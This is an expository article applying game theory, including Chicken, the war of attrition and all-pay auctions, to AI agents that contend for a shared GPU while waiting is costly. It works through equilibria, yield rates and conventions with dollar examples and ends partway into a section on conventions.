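# Bargaining and yielding between AI agents that contend for a shared resource while waiting is costly

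## The contest over one resource and the cost of waiting

AI agents are programs in which a language model, or some other learned system, picks the next action and surrounding software carries it out. Many agents run side by side and need the same resources, such as a processor, a file, a tool or a network slot. Sometimes two agents need a resource that only one can use, and both lose something until the contest is settled. Each can wait in the hope that the other yields, or yield and avoid further loss from waiting. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has described such contests exactly since the 1970s. Evidence of how AI agents behave in them is much newer and more limited.

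Suppose two coding agents, A and B, work for different users on one shared machine, and each needs the only free GPU (a chip used to train and run neural networks) for an hour. Neither job can start while both agents claim the GPU. Suppose also that A's finished work is worth $40 to its user if A gets the GPU now, but $30 if A gives up its claim and uses a slower machine. The same values apply to B.

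An agent yields when it gives up its claim so that the other agent gets the GPU. The value of the resource, V, is how much more an agent gains by winning than by yielding, so V here is $10, not $40. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) makes the same distinction for animals that contend for food. The value of winning the food is the energy the loser must spend to find another item like it, which may be far less than the energy in the food.

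Each minute of standoff also has a cost, called the time cost c. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004), a set of lecture notes, defines it as the sum of two parts: the money a player pays out while the contest lasts, and the interest it loses on what it could already have had by conceding. The formula is c = rL + b, where L is the payoff from conceding, r is the rate at which delay shrinks that payoff, and b is the out-of-pocket cost per unit of time. Suppose each minute of delay reduces the value of the work by 1%, and each agent spends 20 cents a minute on tokens, the word fragments by which model providers bill. Then c = 0.01 × $30 + $0.20 = $0.50 a minute, and twenty minutes of standoff use up the whole $10. An agent's persistence time is how long it is prepared to keep paying before it yields.

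A flat cost of 50 cents is a simplification. With a hard deadline, waiting may cost almost nothing until the job can no longer finish on time, and then cost the job's full value.

### What waiting costs an AI agent, and who pays

A person whose request is stuck turns to other work. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) point out in *The Agent Board* that a blocked agent has none unless its software provides some. Giving the agent several jobs at once is only a partial solution. *AsyncTool* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents multiple tasks and delays the results of their tool calls, found that agents performed clearly worse when they had to work on other tasks while waiting.

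Much of the cost of waiting comes from checking. An agent that polls, meaning that it repeatedly checks whether the resource is free, typically incurs the cost of a model call each time. In a small simulation by Hunt and his co-authors, the cost of plain polling grew about 165-fold as the wait lengthened, while an agent that ended its turn and slept until a message woke it cost the same however long it slept. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports the difference in dollars for agents that watched simulated websites for events such as a new job posting. On tasks stretched to forty minutes, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $4.65 with a tool for sleeping a set time and then looking again. With a tool that watched the page for them, they cost $0.48 and completed more of the tasks (69% against 56%).

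None of these agents had a rival, so the figures are evidence only about the size of c. They suggest that c is partly a design choice. An agent could also save tokens by checking less often, but it would then be slow to notice that its rival had gone, and the GPU would sit idle in the meantime.

The user bears the token bill and the late result, but the agent's behaviour depends on which losses are part of its own objective, the thing its training and instructions make it pursue. If delay isn't part of that objective, the agent has no reason to yield, even though the standoff harms its user. (Some agents can't even tell that they are waiting, because a command that the machine held back for ten minutes looks to them like one that took ten minutes to run.) Maynard Smith thought game theory was easier to apply to animals than to people for a related reason. Under natural selection, food, injury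 and lost time can all be measured by their effect on reproductive success, whereas people's preferences have no common unit. Software agents have no built-in unit either, though in the GPU example both act to get their users the most dollars.

### Contests that agents settle and contests that a scheduler settles

The theory below assumes a resource that only one agent can use, but many computing resources can be shared. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from processor time and disk access. A command cannot run without enough memory, whereas too much demand for processor time or disk access only slows everyone down. If A's and B's jobs both fitted in the GPU's memory, or if each could use half an hour, the agents could bargain over how much each one gets. Neither is possible in the running example, because each job needs the whole chip for the whole hour.

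Timing can also cause problems when capacity is ample. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started eleven coding agents at once on a single account with a model provider. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, wasting about 135,000 tokens and 15 minutes in total. The researchers estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures.

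Their remedy, like that of Zou and colleagues, was a scheduler, a program that decides when each agent can use the resource. Zou and colleagues ran 75 command-line tasks on a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory. When all the tasks ran at once, 11 failed. All 75 finished in 6,837 seconds when each task's peak needs were reserved in advance, and in 3,254 seconds with the scheduler.

Agents still wait under a scheduler, but they gain nothing by trying to outlast each other, because persistence no longer affects when an agent's turn comes. The unscheduled agents in these two experiments weren't playing a strategic waiting game either. Such a game needs two agents that each know of the other and can each choose to stay or go. By default, an agent in one of Zou and colleagues' containers (sealed-off working environments) doesn't know that the others exist, and it may respond to a failure by retrying,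 which makes the crowding worse.

### Chicken: the contest as a single choice

In the simplest model, each agent chooses once whether to hold or yield, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose that if both hold, the machine cancels both claims after twenty minutes, so each agent loses 20 × $0.50 = $10. If both yield, the machine tosses a coin for the GPU, and each agent gains $5 on average. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, with zero set at what an agent gets by yielding at once to a rival that holds.

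| | B holds | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | −$10, −$10 | $10, $0 |
| **A yields** | $0, $10 | $5, $5 |

This is the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other to see who swerves. Each player prefers that the other yield, and both do worst if neither does. Biologists call it hawk-dove. Its ordering of payoffs already appears in a computer simulation in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), where "Hawk" always fought to injure and "Mouse" retreated at the first dangerous blow. On average, a Hawk scored 80 points against a Mouse and −19.5 against another Hawk, while a Mouse scored 19.5 against a Hawk and 29 against another Mouse.

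A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Chicken has two in which neither player randomises. If B is going to hold, A does better to yield ($0 beats −$10), and if A is going to yield, B does better to hold ($10 beats $5), so "A yields, B holds" is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is "B yields, A holds". Both put the GPU to use without delay. But the table doesn't show which equilibrium the agents are in, and A and B are alike in every respect. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* states that in equilibrium each player's beliefs about the others' choices are correct. Two agents that each expect the other to yield will both hold, each acting sensibly on a false belief.

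In the third equilibrium, A and B use the same mixed strategy, which means each chooses between holding and yielding at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability that B holds. Holding then gives A an average of −10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 20p dollars, and yielding gives 5(1 − p) = 5 − 5p. The two are equal when p = 1/3, so A has no reason to prefer either action. If A also holds with probability 1/3, B has no reason to prefer either action. Each agent averages $3.33. Both hold one time in nine, and together they lose, on average, a third of the GPU's value.

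### Adding time: the war of attrition

Chicken doesn't let agents choose how long to hold. The −$10 payoff when both agents hold came from a twenty-minute limit written into the rules, and an agent that chose to hold could not change its mind at minute three. In an actual standoff, the agents decide how long it lasts. The war of attrition includes this decision by having each player choose how long to persist, instead of whether to hold or yield. Each player pays for the time until one yields, and the one that stays gets the resource.

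Say A is prepared to wait twelve minutes and B eight. B yields at minute eight, when both have paid 8 × $0.50 = $4, so A comes out $6 ahead and B $4 behind. A never pays for the other four minutes it was prepared to wait. In general, if B yields first, at time t, A receives V − ct and B receives −ct. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, reduce the game to two essentials: at any moment a player does better if the other concedes, and a player that is going to concede first prefers to do so sooner.

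The pure equilibria of Chicken have counterparts here, in which one agent yields at once and the other would never have yielded. Levin calls these outcomes efficient because nobody waits. In another equilibrium, both agents wait a random time.

A threat to keep waiting may also lack credibility. Suppose both agents know that A's token budget will force it out after 50 minutes and that B has no such limit. If A plans to stay the full 50 minutes, outlasting it would cost B $25 for a $10 prize, so B yields at once. A then wins at no cost and has no reason to change its plan. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it rests on a threat that A would not carry out, as backward induction shows. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe this method as settling the last moves first and then working back in time. After minute 30, B is less than twenty minutes from certain victory, which costs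 it less than $10, so B will stay. Knowing that, A would quit by minute 30. This means that after minute 10, B is again less than twenty minutes from victory and will stay, so A would quit by minute 10. By the same reasoning, A should quit at the start. Levin draws the same conclusion for any player known to have a fixed limit.

Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it passes this test, meaning that each player's plan would still be worth following from every point the game could reach, including points the plan itself would avoid. Hendricks and colleagues recommend the test for cases where players cannot commit in advance to a quitting time. This applies to an agent that reconsiders each time it polls. If A were instead a script with a fixed timeout that nothing could override, its threat would be credible, provided B knew about the timeout.

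The waiting game was first studied in biology. Maynard Smith and Price argued that animals of the same species seldom fight to the death because those that retaliate make all-out aggression disadvantageous. For contests in which two animals only display and neither can seriously harm the other, they briefly proposed that the one prepared to continue longer wins. Maynard Smith worked out the theory the following year. When two birds compete for a territory too small for both, the cost of waiting is the energy spent on display and the delay in starting to breed.

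Maynard Smith was looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare newcomer can beat once the population has adopted it, and he showed that no fixed persistence time qualifies. In the GPU case, if every agent waited exactly eight minutes and a coin toss broke the tie, each would average $5 − $4 = $1. An agent that waited a few seconds longer would win every time and make about $6. The same strategy would beat any longer fixed wait. Once the common time passes ten minutes, the average agent also loses money and would do better to yield at once. Only a random persistence time can be stable in a contest between equals. Maynard Smith remarked that rational players would agree to toss a coin and have the loser leave immediately, which in the GPU case is worth an average of $5 to each agent.

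Economists came to see the same game as an auction in which each agent's persistence time is its bid. A's twelve minutes are a bid of $6, and B's eight are a bid of $4. The higher bidder wins, and both pay the lower bid. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, suggest that "second-price all-pay auction" would be a better name, since the loser pays its own bid and the winner pays the second-highest. In the first-price version, each bidder pays its own bid, so A would pay for all twelve minutes and net $4 instead of $6. Bids in such an auction are sealed, whereas agents in a standoff can watch each other. With two players this changes little, because each can learn only that the other hasn't left yet, and the game ends once one leaves.

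Krishna and Morgan studied bidders who each hold some private information about the prize. When the bidders' information tends to agree, but not too closely, they pay at least as much on average in a war of attrition as in any other sealed-bid format known at the time. A seller would see that as an advantage, but the GPU has no seller, and only the company that bills for the tokens receives what the two agents spend.

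## Random waiting between equally placed agents

Maynard Smith's argument gives equal contenders a random persistence time but not its probability distribution. The distribution follows from the condition that, at every moment, an agent must be exactly as well off yielding as waiting a little longer. For easier arithmetic, let the GPU now be worth V = $60 to each agent, and let each minute of standoff cost each of them c = $1. Both agents know these figures, a situation game theorists call complete information. Neither has a deadline, and after yielding, an agent gains and loses nothing more.

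### The yield rate c/V

Suppose neither agent has yielded yet and A considers staying for one more short interval, dt. Staying costs A c × dt and gives it a λ × dt chance of gaining V, where λ is the rate at which B yields. A is indifferent between staying and leaving when c × dt = V × λ × dt, as Bulow writes in the lecture notes that Levin revised, so λ = c/V, or 1/60 per minute. A would never want to leave if B yielded faster than this and would leave at once if B yielded more slowly, so A is willing to randomise only when B yields at this rate. The same reasoning from B's side fixes A's rate.

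The condition doesn't depend on how long the contest has lasted. The Incidental Economist's *War of Attrition* points out that money already spent in a long contest is gone whatever a contestant does next. A therefore faces the same choice at minute 50 as at the start. This assumes that the contestants learn nothing during the contest, which the University of Maryland's *War of attrition* lists among the model's assumptions. If A could see from B's logs that B's budget was running low, A would have a reason to stay.

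A constant yield rate makes persistence times exponential. The chance that an agent is still prepared to wait after t minutes is e^(−ct/V), and its mean persistence time is V/c, here 60 minutes. The contest ends when either agent yields, so the two rates of 1/60 per minute add up to 1/30. It therefore lasts 30 minutes on average, and each agent pays an average of $30. Each wins half the time, which is also worth $30 on average, so each agent's expected net gain is zero. Together they spend an average of $60, the GPU's whole value, which economists call full dissipation. About one contest in seven lasts more than an hour, and then even the winner loses money.

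No other plan would do better against such a rival. Suppose A plans to leave after 30 minutes if B has not yielded. B yields within that time with probability 39.3%, which is worth $23.61 to A on average. A waits an average of 23.61 minutes, which costs it $23.61. The average gain and cost are also equal for any other length of wait.

This indifference is also a weakness of the equilibrium. A gains nothing by yielding at a rate of 1/60 per minute instead of some other rate, and that rate only serves to keep B indifferent. If B's mean persistence were 50 minutes, each further minute of waiting would cost A $1 and return $1.20 on average, so A should never yield. At 70 minutes the return would fall to 86 cents, and A should yield immediately. An agent that slightly misjudges its rival's persistence therefore has reason either to never yield or to yield at once.

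The total loss doesn't depend on c. The page-watching tool that Maldaner and colleagues tested cut the cost of waiting to about a tenth. If c fell that much here, agents in the random equilibrium would yield at a tenth of the rate. The average contest would leave the GPU idle for 300 minutes instead of 30, and each agent would still pay $30.

The loss also does not depend on a constant cost per minute. *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation* (2017) derives the equilibrium for any total cost that rises with time. If g(t) is what an agent has paid by time t, the density of persistence times is (g′(t)/V) × e^(−g(t)/V). The yield rate at each moment is the current cost per minute divided by V. If waiting cost 50 cents a minute for the first hour and $3 a minute after that, the yield rate would jump from 1/120 to 1/20 per minute at the hour, but the amount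 each agent is prepared to spend would still average $60.

### Deciding in rounds

An agent that polls decides at intervals, not continuously. Suppose both agents choose simultaneously in each round whether to stay or yield. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) uses rules that suit this case. The agents incur a loss in a round only if both stay, and an agent that yields gets zero even if the other also yields that round.

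Now let c be the cost of one round and q the chance that B yields in it. If A stays, it wins V with probability q. With probability 1 − q, it pays c and enters another round, which is worth zero because A will again be indifferent between staying and yielding. Staying is therefore worth qV − (1 − q)c. Yielding is worth zero, so A is indifferent when q = c/(V + c). With one-minute rounds, q is 1/61, close to the 1/60 of continuous time.

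| Time between decisions | Chance of yielding in each round | Average spent by each agent | Contests in which both yield and nobody gets the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1/61 | $29.75 | 1 in 121 |
| 20 minutes | 1/4 | $25.71 | 1 in 7 |
| 60 minutes | 1/2 | $20.00 | 1 in 3 |

Agents that decide less often spend less on waiting, but they yield at the same time more often and leave the GPU unused. The two losses add up to $60 in every row.

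If the agents must instead pay for each round before they learn whether the other has left, q is exactly c/V. If a coin toss awards the GPU when both yield, as in the Chicken game between A and B, yielding is no longer worthless, and each agent expects to gain about 50 cents with one-minute rounds and almost $18 with hour-long ones. The rule for simultaneous yielding therefore matters mainly to agents that check rarely.

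### Equilibria in which one agent never yields

The game still has equilibria without waiting, in which agent A yields at once because agent B never would. Backward induction ruled out the threat of an agent with a known token budget, but it doesn't apply here because the game has no last moment to start from. If A stays by mistake, B can expect A to yield at the next moment, so B has good reason to stay too. The same equilibrium exists with the roles reversed.

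Gieczewski, restating the classic results, describes a continuum of equilibria between these extremes, in which one agent yields at the very start with some probability p and both yield at the usual rates if the contest continues. If A yields at the start half the time, B expects $30, A expects $0, and the average total loss falls from $60 to $30. Hendricks and colleagues prove in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* that only one agent can yield at the start with positive probability, because if B might yield in the first instant, A gains by staying for that instant.

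The same V and c are thus consistent with any loss from zero to the GPU's whole value. According to Gieczewski, the classic model does not determine who should win or how long the loser should hold out.

Two copies of one program, with the same instructions and nothing to tell them apart, cannot deliberately play an equilibrium in which they act differently, so the random equilibrium is the natural candidate for them. Gieczewski accepts the common practice of concentrating on it when the players are symmetric. But copies of a program usually differ in something both can see, such as a process number or time of arrival. A convention based on that difference could move them to an equilibrium without waiting, and an observer could not tell from V or c whether they had such a convention.

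### A known deadline

Suppose both agents know that the contest will end at a fixed time, and that a coin toss will award the GPU if both are still waiting. A tie is then worth half the prize minus the cost of waiting. *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012) gives the same payoff to players who quit at the same moment. In an open-ended contest in continuous time, the rule for ties has no effect because the chance of an exact tie is zero.

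When there is a deadline, the possibility of a tie affects whether agents yield. With 20 minutes left, an agent that stays to the end pays $20 more for a coin toss worth $30, even if its rival never yields. Yielding brings nothing, so neither agent yields. Staying breaks even when the remaining cost equals V/2, which happens V/(2c) before the deadline, or 30 minutes in this example.

If the deadline is 90 minutes away, both agents in the random equilibrium yield at the usual rate of 1/60 per minute for the first hour and then stop yielding. About 13.5% of contests reach the hour mark, and all of those run to the deadline. Each agent still pays $30 on average and has an expected net gain of zero, so this deadline saves nothing. If the deadline is less than 30 minutes from the start, each agent does best by staying to the end, whatever the other does, and each gains more than in a longer contest.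 With a five-minute limit, each has an expected net gain of $25.

The equilibrium also depends on what the agents lose at the deadline. If they lose only the GPU, the quiet period disappears and the yield rate stays at c/V to the end. If they also lose what yielding would have secured, such as the last slot on the slower machine, there is no random equilibrium. An agent that waits a moment too long loses the whole slot, and its rival's chance of yielding in that moment is too small to make up for the loss. Hendricks and colleagues give the example of oil companies that lose a lease if they haven't drilled by a certain date. They add that random equilibria return if time moves in rounds, because the last round is in effect a game of Chicken.

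With a deadline, a random equilibrium also requires the agents to be alike, because both must stop yielding at the same moment. If waiting cost B $1.20 a minute instead of $1, B's quiet period would be 25 minutes and A's 30, so no random equilibrium would exist. In an open-ended contest with fixed costs, a random equilibrium can exist despite such differences. Hendricks and colleagues therefore expected random equilibria mainly where the horizon is infinite or the players are symmetric. Many agents' tasks meet neither condition, because users set deadlines and the agents' fallback options differ.

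### Contests whose conditions shift

Hendricks and colleagues allow payoffs to change over time, but only in ways both players can foresee. Token prices and machine loads are less predictable, and several economists have asked whether players still wait for random lengths of time when conditions change unpredictably.

Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, consider two firms that share a market whose conditions fluctuate randomly. Both firms see the current conditions, earn the same profit or loss from them, and decide whether to leave based on them alone. The firms differ only in what each can collect by leaving, called its outside option. The authors prove that no random equilibrium exists if the outside options differ and conditions fluctuate, however slightly.

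In the proof, each firm has a threshold, a level of market conditions below which it would leave even if it were sure its rival would stay forever. The firm with the better outside option has the higher threshold. A firm always prefers to stay when conditions are above its threshold, so it can only randomise below it. Georgiadis and colleagues show that if the firms randomise, both must do so over the same range of conditions, and that this range must extend up to each firm's threshold, which is impossible when the thresholds differ. In the equilibria that remain, one firm leaves when conditions fall to its threshold and the other never leaves, so neither wastes money trying to outlast the other. If the outside options are close enough, either firm can be the one that leaves.

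Both conditions are necessary, because random equilibria reappear if the firms are identical or the market's path is predictable. In the GPU example, the theorem suggests that a fluctuating token price and a slightly better fallback machine for one agent would be enough to rule out the $60 loss.

That conclusion depends on which strategies the agents may use. Georgiadis and colleagues let a firm randomise only over continuous ranges of conditions, as Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023) point out in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*. Décamps and colleagues also let a firm leave with some probability each time conditions touch one particular level. They then construct an equilibrium in which the firm with the worse outside option randomises at its own threshold, and its rival leaves for certain once conditions fall to a lower level. Both firms may then stay on in the hope that the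 other leaves, even though their outside options differ, provided the difference isn't too large.

The reply restores some wasteful waiting, but not the equilibrium with yield rate c/V. Décamps and colleagues agree that in a fluctuating market the ordinary random equilibrium disappears if the firms differ even slightly. They also acknowledge that their result increases the number of equilibria instead of reducing it.

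In Gieczewski's model, conditions shift in one player's favour at the other's expense, like market shares in a price war, and both players see the shifts. He assumes that conditions have no tendency to return to the middle, and that a player would profit from continuing if conditions moved far enough in its favour. He proves that the contest then has essentially one subgame perfect equilibrium. Both players stay while conditions are within a middle band, and a player yields when conditions move far enough against it. Neither player randomises, so chance enters only through the shifts in conditions.

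Only one such band is possible. If a second equilibrium had the whole band shifted towards conditions worse for A, then A would face higher costs throughout the contest for the same prize and would no longer be willing to stay as long as that equilibrium requires.

In this equilibrium, as the shifts in conditions become arbitrarily slow, the player with the higher cost relative to its prize yields at once. If the players are evenly matched, neither yields at once, and each expects a quarter of V, or $15 in the GPU example. The total loss in that example is $30, half the loss in the classic random equilibrium. Gieczewski compares this case to two players who repeatedly win or lose a worthless token from each other until one has none left and surrenders. They would do better to let the first token decide the contest, which amounts to tossing a coin.

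Logs of how long standoffs between agents last could distinguish the two theories, if they covered enough comparable contests. With a constant yield rate, a contest is more likely to end in its first minute than in any later one. In Gieczewski's equilibrium, very short contests are rare because conditions need time to reach the edge of the band, and the most common length is intermediate.

He also lets a player give up part of the prize and keep contesting the rest. This can help if the part given up matters more to the rival, who then has less reason to fight on, but it never helps if both players value every part equally, as with a pot of money.

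### When waiting earns money

In all of these models, the agents would prefer the contest to end sooner. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which each player earns money while it waits but must move eventually. The main example is two shops selling old stock at an old price after the cost of new stock has risen. Each shop profits while it holds the old price. When one raises its price, the other gets all the customers and may earn more, but its stock runs down faster and it may be unable to fill its orders. The model treats this risk as a penalty on whichever player is still waiting when the other moves.

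The stock makes waiting profitable and limits how long an agent can wait. Stańczak and Struski list non-renewable reserved AI compute as another possible example, though they work out only the pricing case in full and discuss machine maintenance more briefly. For instance, two agents might each serve paying users from a prepaid block of compute before switching to a newer system.

Suppose each agent earns $1 a minute while it waits, whether or not the other has moved, the last to move pays a $20 penalty, and both must move within 60 minutes. No pair of fixed times is an equilibrium. An agent due to move first would gain by waiting until just before its rival moves, and if both planned to move at the same time, each would gain by moving slightly earlier. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both wait for the first 40 minutes, and each then moves at a random time, with all times in the last 20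 minutes equally likely. During those 20 minutes, waiting another minute earns an agent $1 but adds a one-in-twenty chance of the $20 penalty, so the gain equals the expected loss. If the rival's departure doubled the remaining agent's earnings per minute, the period of random moves would shrink to about 14 minutes.

The proof requires each player to choose its date in advance and keep to it even after the other has moved. Stańczak and Struski defend this assumption for firms that book maintenance crews or schedule promotions, and they show that the equilibrium survives if changing a date is costly enough. The assumption fits a scheduled script but not an agent that reconsiders every time it polls, because once its rival has moved, the penalty is already due and the agent may earn more by staying longer than it planned.

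## How differences between agents decide who yields

The random equilibrium of an open-ended contest still exists when the agents differ, but it favours the agent that values the resource less. Suppose the GPU is worth $60 to A and $30 to B, each minute of standoff costs each agent $1, and both know these figures. Each agent must yield at a rate that keeps its rival indifferent between yielding and waiting. That rate is c/V, where c is the cost per minute of waiting and V is the rival's value. A therefore yields at a rate of 1/30 per minute and B at 1/60, so A wins only one contest in three even though the GPU is worth twice as much to it.

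The average contest lasts 20 minutes and costs each agent $20. A wins $60 a third of the time and B wins $30 two-thirds of the time, so each has an expected net gain of zero, as equal agents do.

Differences in cost have the same effect. If the GPU were worth $60 to both agents but waiting cost A $1 a minute and B $2, A would again yield at a rate of 1/30 per minute and B at 1/60, so the agent with the lower waiting cost would usually lose. Only the ratio of value to cost matters, so doubling both for one agent would not change either rate.

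The result looks stranger still if A's stake grows. Suppose the GPU becomes worth $120 to A because its job is urgent. A's yield rate stays at 1/30, because it depends on B's figures, but B's rate falls to 1/120, so A now wins only one contest in five. B would have to respond to A's higher stake by holding out longer, and it is hard to see how two agents would come to behave this way. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this equilibrium "quirky".

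### Why the weaker agent should yield at once

In the equilibria without waiting, either agent could be the one that yields at once. Biologists' answer, given in the University of Maryland lecture slide *Asymmetric war-of-attrition*, is that the animal with the larger ratio of value to cost wins. This is intuitive, but the game alone doesn't imply it.

In *Reputation and Patience in the “War of Attrition”*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson argue for the intuitive equilibrium, in which the weaker player, such as the more impatient one, concedes immediately. They change the game slightly by allowing for the possibility that a player follows some fixed "irrational" strategy. Depending on the strategies they add, this may be the only equilibrium that remains.

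Myatt considers a variant that suits software well, in which a player that tries to leave sometimes fails and has to stay forever. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of hanging and never releasing its claim. If only a hung A could still be present, B would have no reason to keep waiting and would have done better to leave earlier. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the chance that each agent is still present must fall to 1% at the same moment. If A yields at a rate of 1/30 per minute, its chance falls to 1% after 138 minutes. If B yields at 1/60 per minute, its chance is still 10% at that time. They can reach 1% together only if B yields at the very start with probability 90%. If the chance of hanging is one in 10,000, that probability rises to 99%.

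The perverse yield rates produce this sensible result. A working A would yield quickly, so if A stays, it soon looks as if it has hung, and B usually does best not to start. An agent that stays because it is stubborn has the same effect on its rival. The effect is weaker when the agents are nearly equal. If the GPU were worth $54 to B, a 1% chance of hanging would make B yield at the start only 37% of the time.

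### Values that only the agent itself knows

Agents that work for different users often don't know what the resource is worth to each other. Suppose each agent knows its own value, v, and believes that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Waiting costs 1 per unit of time. In the GPU example, one unit of value is $60 and one unit of time is an hour, so values run from $0 to $60.

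An agent with a higher value has more to gain from staying, so its persistence time T(v) should be longer. At the moment when an agent with value v is due to yield, any rival with a lower value has already gone, and the remaining rival's value lies between v and 1. The chance that it lies in the next small step, dv, and that the rival is therefore about to leave, is dv/(1 − v). Waiting for that to happen costs dT. The agent yields at the point where this cost equals the expected gain:

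dT = v × dv/(1 − v)

An agent with a value of zero doesn't wait at all. Adding up the steps from 0 to v gives

T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v)

An agent that values the resource at 0.5 waits up to 0.19 before yielding, and one that values it at 0.9 waits up to 1.40. In the GPU example, the agent that values the GPU at $30 leaves after 11.6 minutes, and the one that values it at $54 leaves after 84 minutes. The second agent is willing to spend more than the GPU is worth to it because it can't recover what it has already spent.

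Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, credit this type of equilibrium to Bishop and Cannings (1978). Each agent has one best time to leave and does strictly worse at any other, whereas the c/V equilibrium relies on agents being indifferent about when they leave. For instance, when agents with a value of 0.5 are leaving, an agent with a value of 0.9 expects to gain $1.80 for each further dollar it spends on waiting.

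Since T rises with v, the agent with the higher value always wins. The contest ends when the other agent leaves, so the lower value determines how much each agent loses by waiting. That value averages 1/3, and −ln(1 − v) evaluated at it averages 1/2, so each agent loses 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 on average, and together they lose 1/3. The winner's value averages 2/3, so the combined loss is half of that, whereas two agents with equal and known values lose the resource's full value to waiting.

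The figure of 1/3 agrees with the revenue equivalence principle from auction theory. Krishna and Morgan explain that when risk-neutral bidders have independent information from the same distribution, the standard auction formats raise the same revenue on average. If someone sold the GPU to the higher bidder at the lower bid, the price would also average 1/3.

The contest gives the GPU to the agent that values it most, but the agents lose more by waiting than they gain from the better allocation. A coin toss would give the GPU to an agent with an average value of 1/2, without any waiting. In the contest, the winner's average value is 2/3, but the two agents together lose an average of 1/3 by waiting, which leaves them 1/3 between them. Even agents with high values do no better in the contest than with a coin toss. An agent with value v nets v²/2 on average in the contest and v/2 from a coin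 toss, and v/2 is at least as large for every v between 0 and 1.

### A visible difference that affects nothing

The formula treats the two agents alike. Nalebuff and Riley showed that if the agents can see any difference between them, even one that doesn't affect values or costs, the game also has a continuum of equilibria in which one kind of agent is aggressive and the other passive.

Suppose agents come in two colours, blue and red, with the same distribution of values. At each moment, blue agents with a certain value are due to yield, and so are red agents with a certain value. The two indifference conditions determine how these two values rise together, but not which blue value is paired with which red one. If each agent's value v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the ratio v/(1 − v) for the red agent due to yield must stay a constant multiple of the ratio for the blue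 agent due to yield, and any positive multiple gives an equilibrium.

If the multiple is 1, colour doesn't matter. If it is 1/9, a red agent with a value of 0.1 holds out exactly as long as a blue agent with a value of 0.5. In the GPU example, a blue agent with a value of $30 leaves after about two minutes, while a red agent with the same value stays for almost thirty. Both behave sensibly, because the blue agent's rivals hold out and the red agent's rivals soon leave.

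The table shows what their equations imply for the GPU example. In the last column, blue always yields at once.

| Average per contest | Colour ignored | Multiple of 1/9 | Blue always yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the winner | $40.00 | $36.30 | $30.00 |
| Spent by both on waiting | $20.00 | $12.60 | $0 |
| Net gain of the red agent | $10.00 | $21.33 | $30.00 |
| Net gain of the blue agent | $10.00 | $2.37 | $0 |

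The more lopsided the equilibrium, the more often the GPU goes to the agent that values it less. The reduction in waiting outweighs this overall, though blue agents are still worse off. Nalebuff and Riley imagine birds of two colours, with each colour aggressively defending a different level of the trees, so that both gain by losing less in combat. Software agents would share the gain in the same way if a mark favoured each of them in turn.

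Nalebuff and Riley doubted that the extreme case, in which one class always yields and the other threatens never to, could survive evolution. If blue agents never resist, a red agent that would give up after five minutes does as well as one that would never give up, so selection does not preserve the threat. In the less extreme equilibria, blue agents that value the resource highly do resist, and red agents that would give up too early do worse. Nalebuff and Riley therefore expected pecking orders in which lower-ranking animals occasionally mount a serious challenge.

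How the equilibria in the continuum differ depends on how common low values are. According to Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), they differ in some cases in how aggressive the two sides are relative to each other, and in others in how many agents concede immediately. In the GPU example they differ in relative aggressiveness, because values near zero are as common as any others. If every job were worth at least $10, they would differ in how many agents concede immediately, and in all but one of the equilibria some agents on one side would do so.

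### Beliefs about strength

Nalebuff and Riley also showed that the continuum of equilibria disappears if there is a small chance that agents never concede. If both colours have the same chance of never conceding and the same distribution of values, the only equilibrium left is the one that ignores colour.

Colour matters again if it carries information about value. Myatt studies players whose values come from different distributions, and considers three changes to the game: the possibility that a player fails to exit, a distant time limit, and a rule that charges the winner a little for how long it had planned to hold out. Each change leaves only one equilibrium. As the change shrinks towards zero, the player that seems weaker beforehand almost always yields at the start, even if its actual value is higher.

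A player seems strong in this sense if it is much more likely to have a very high value. A player with a lower average value can therefore be the stronger one if its value is more uncertain. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) makes this point more generally. An agent that has always run routine jobs might therefore yield to one whose user is unknown, which would hurt its own user when a job was urgent. Users would also have reason to exaggerate how much their work matters.

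How quickly the weaker player leaves depends on the size of the change. In one of Myatt's examples, the players' values average 1 and 2/3, and the time limit of 10 lets a player spend up to ten times the larger average. When the weaker player's value is at its median, that value has a 37% chance of being the higher of the two, but the player has only a 15% chance of winning. Myatt therefore describes exit as rapid rather than instant when the change is more than negligible. He also suggests that real contests may last longer because a player that seems weak may stay in the hope that events will change its opponent's opinion.

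### Conventions: letting a label decide

Software agents contending for a resource often differ in ways that both could use to settle who yields. One agent asked first, one may already hold the resource, one may work for a more senior user, and each may have an ID number. A convention is a shared rule for deciding who yields based on such a difference.

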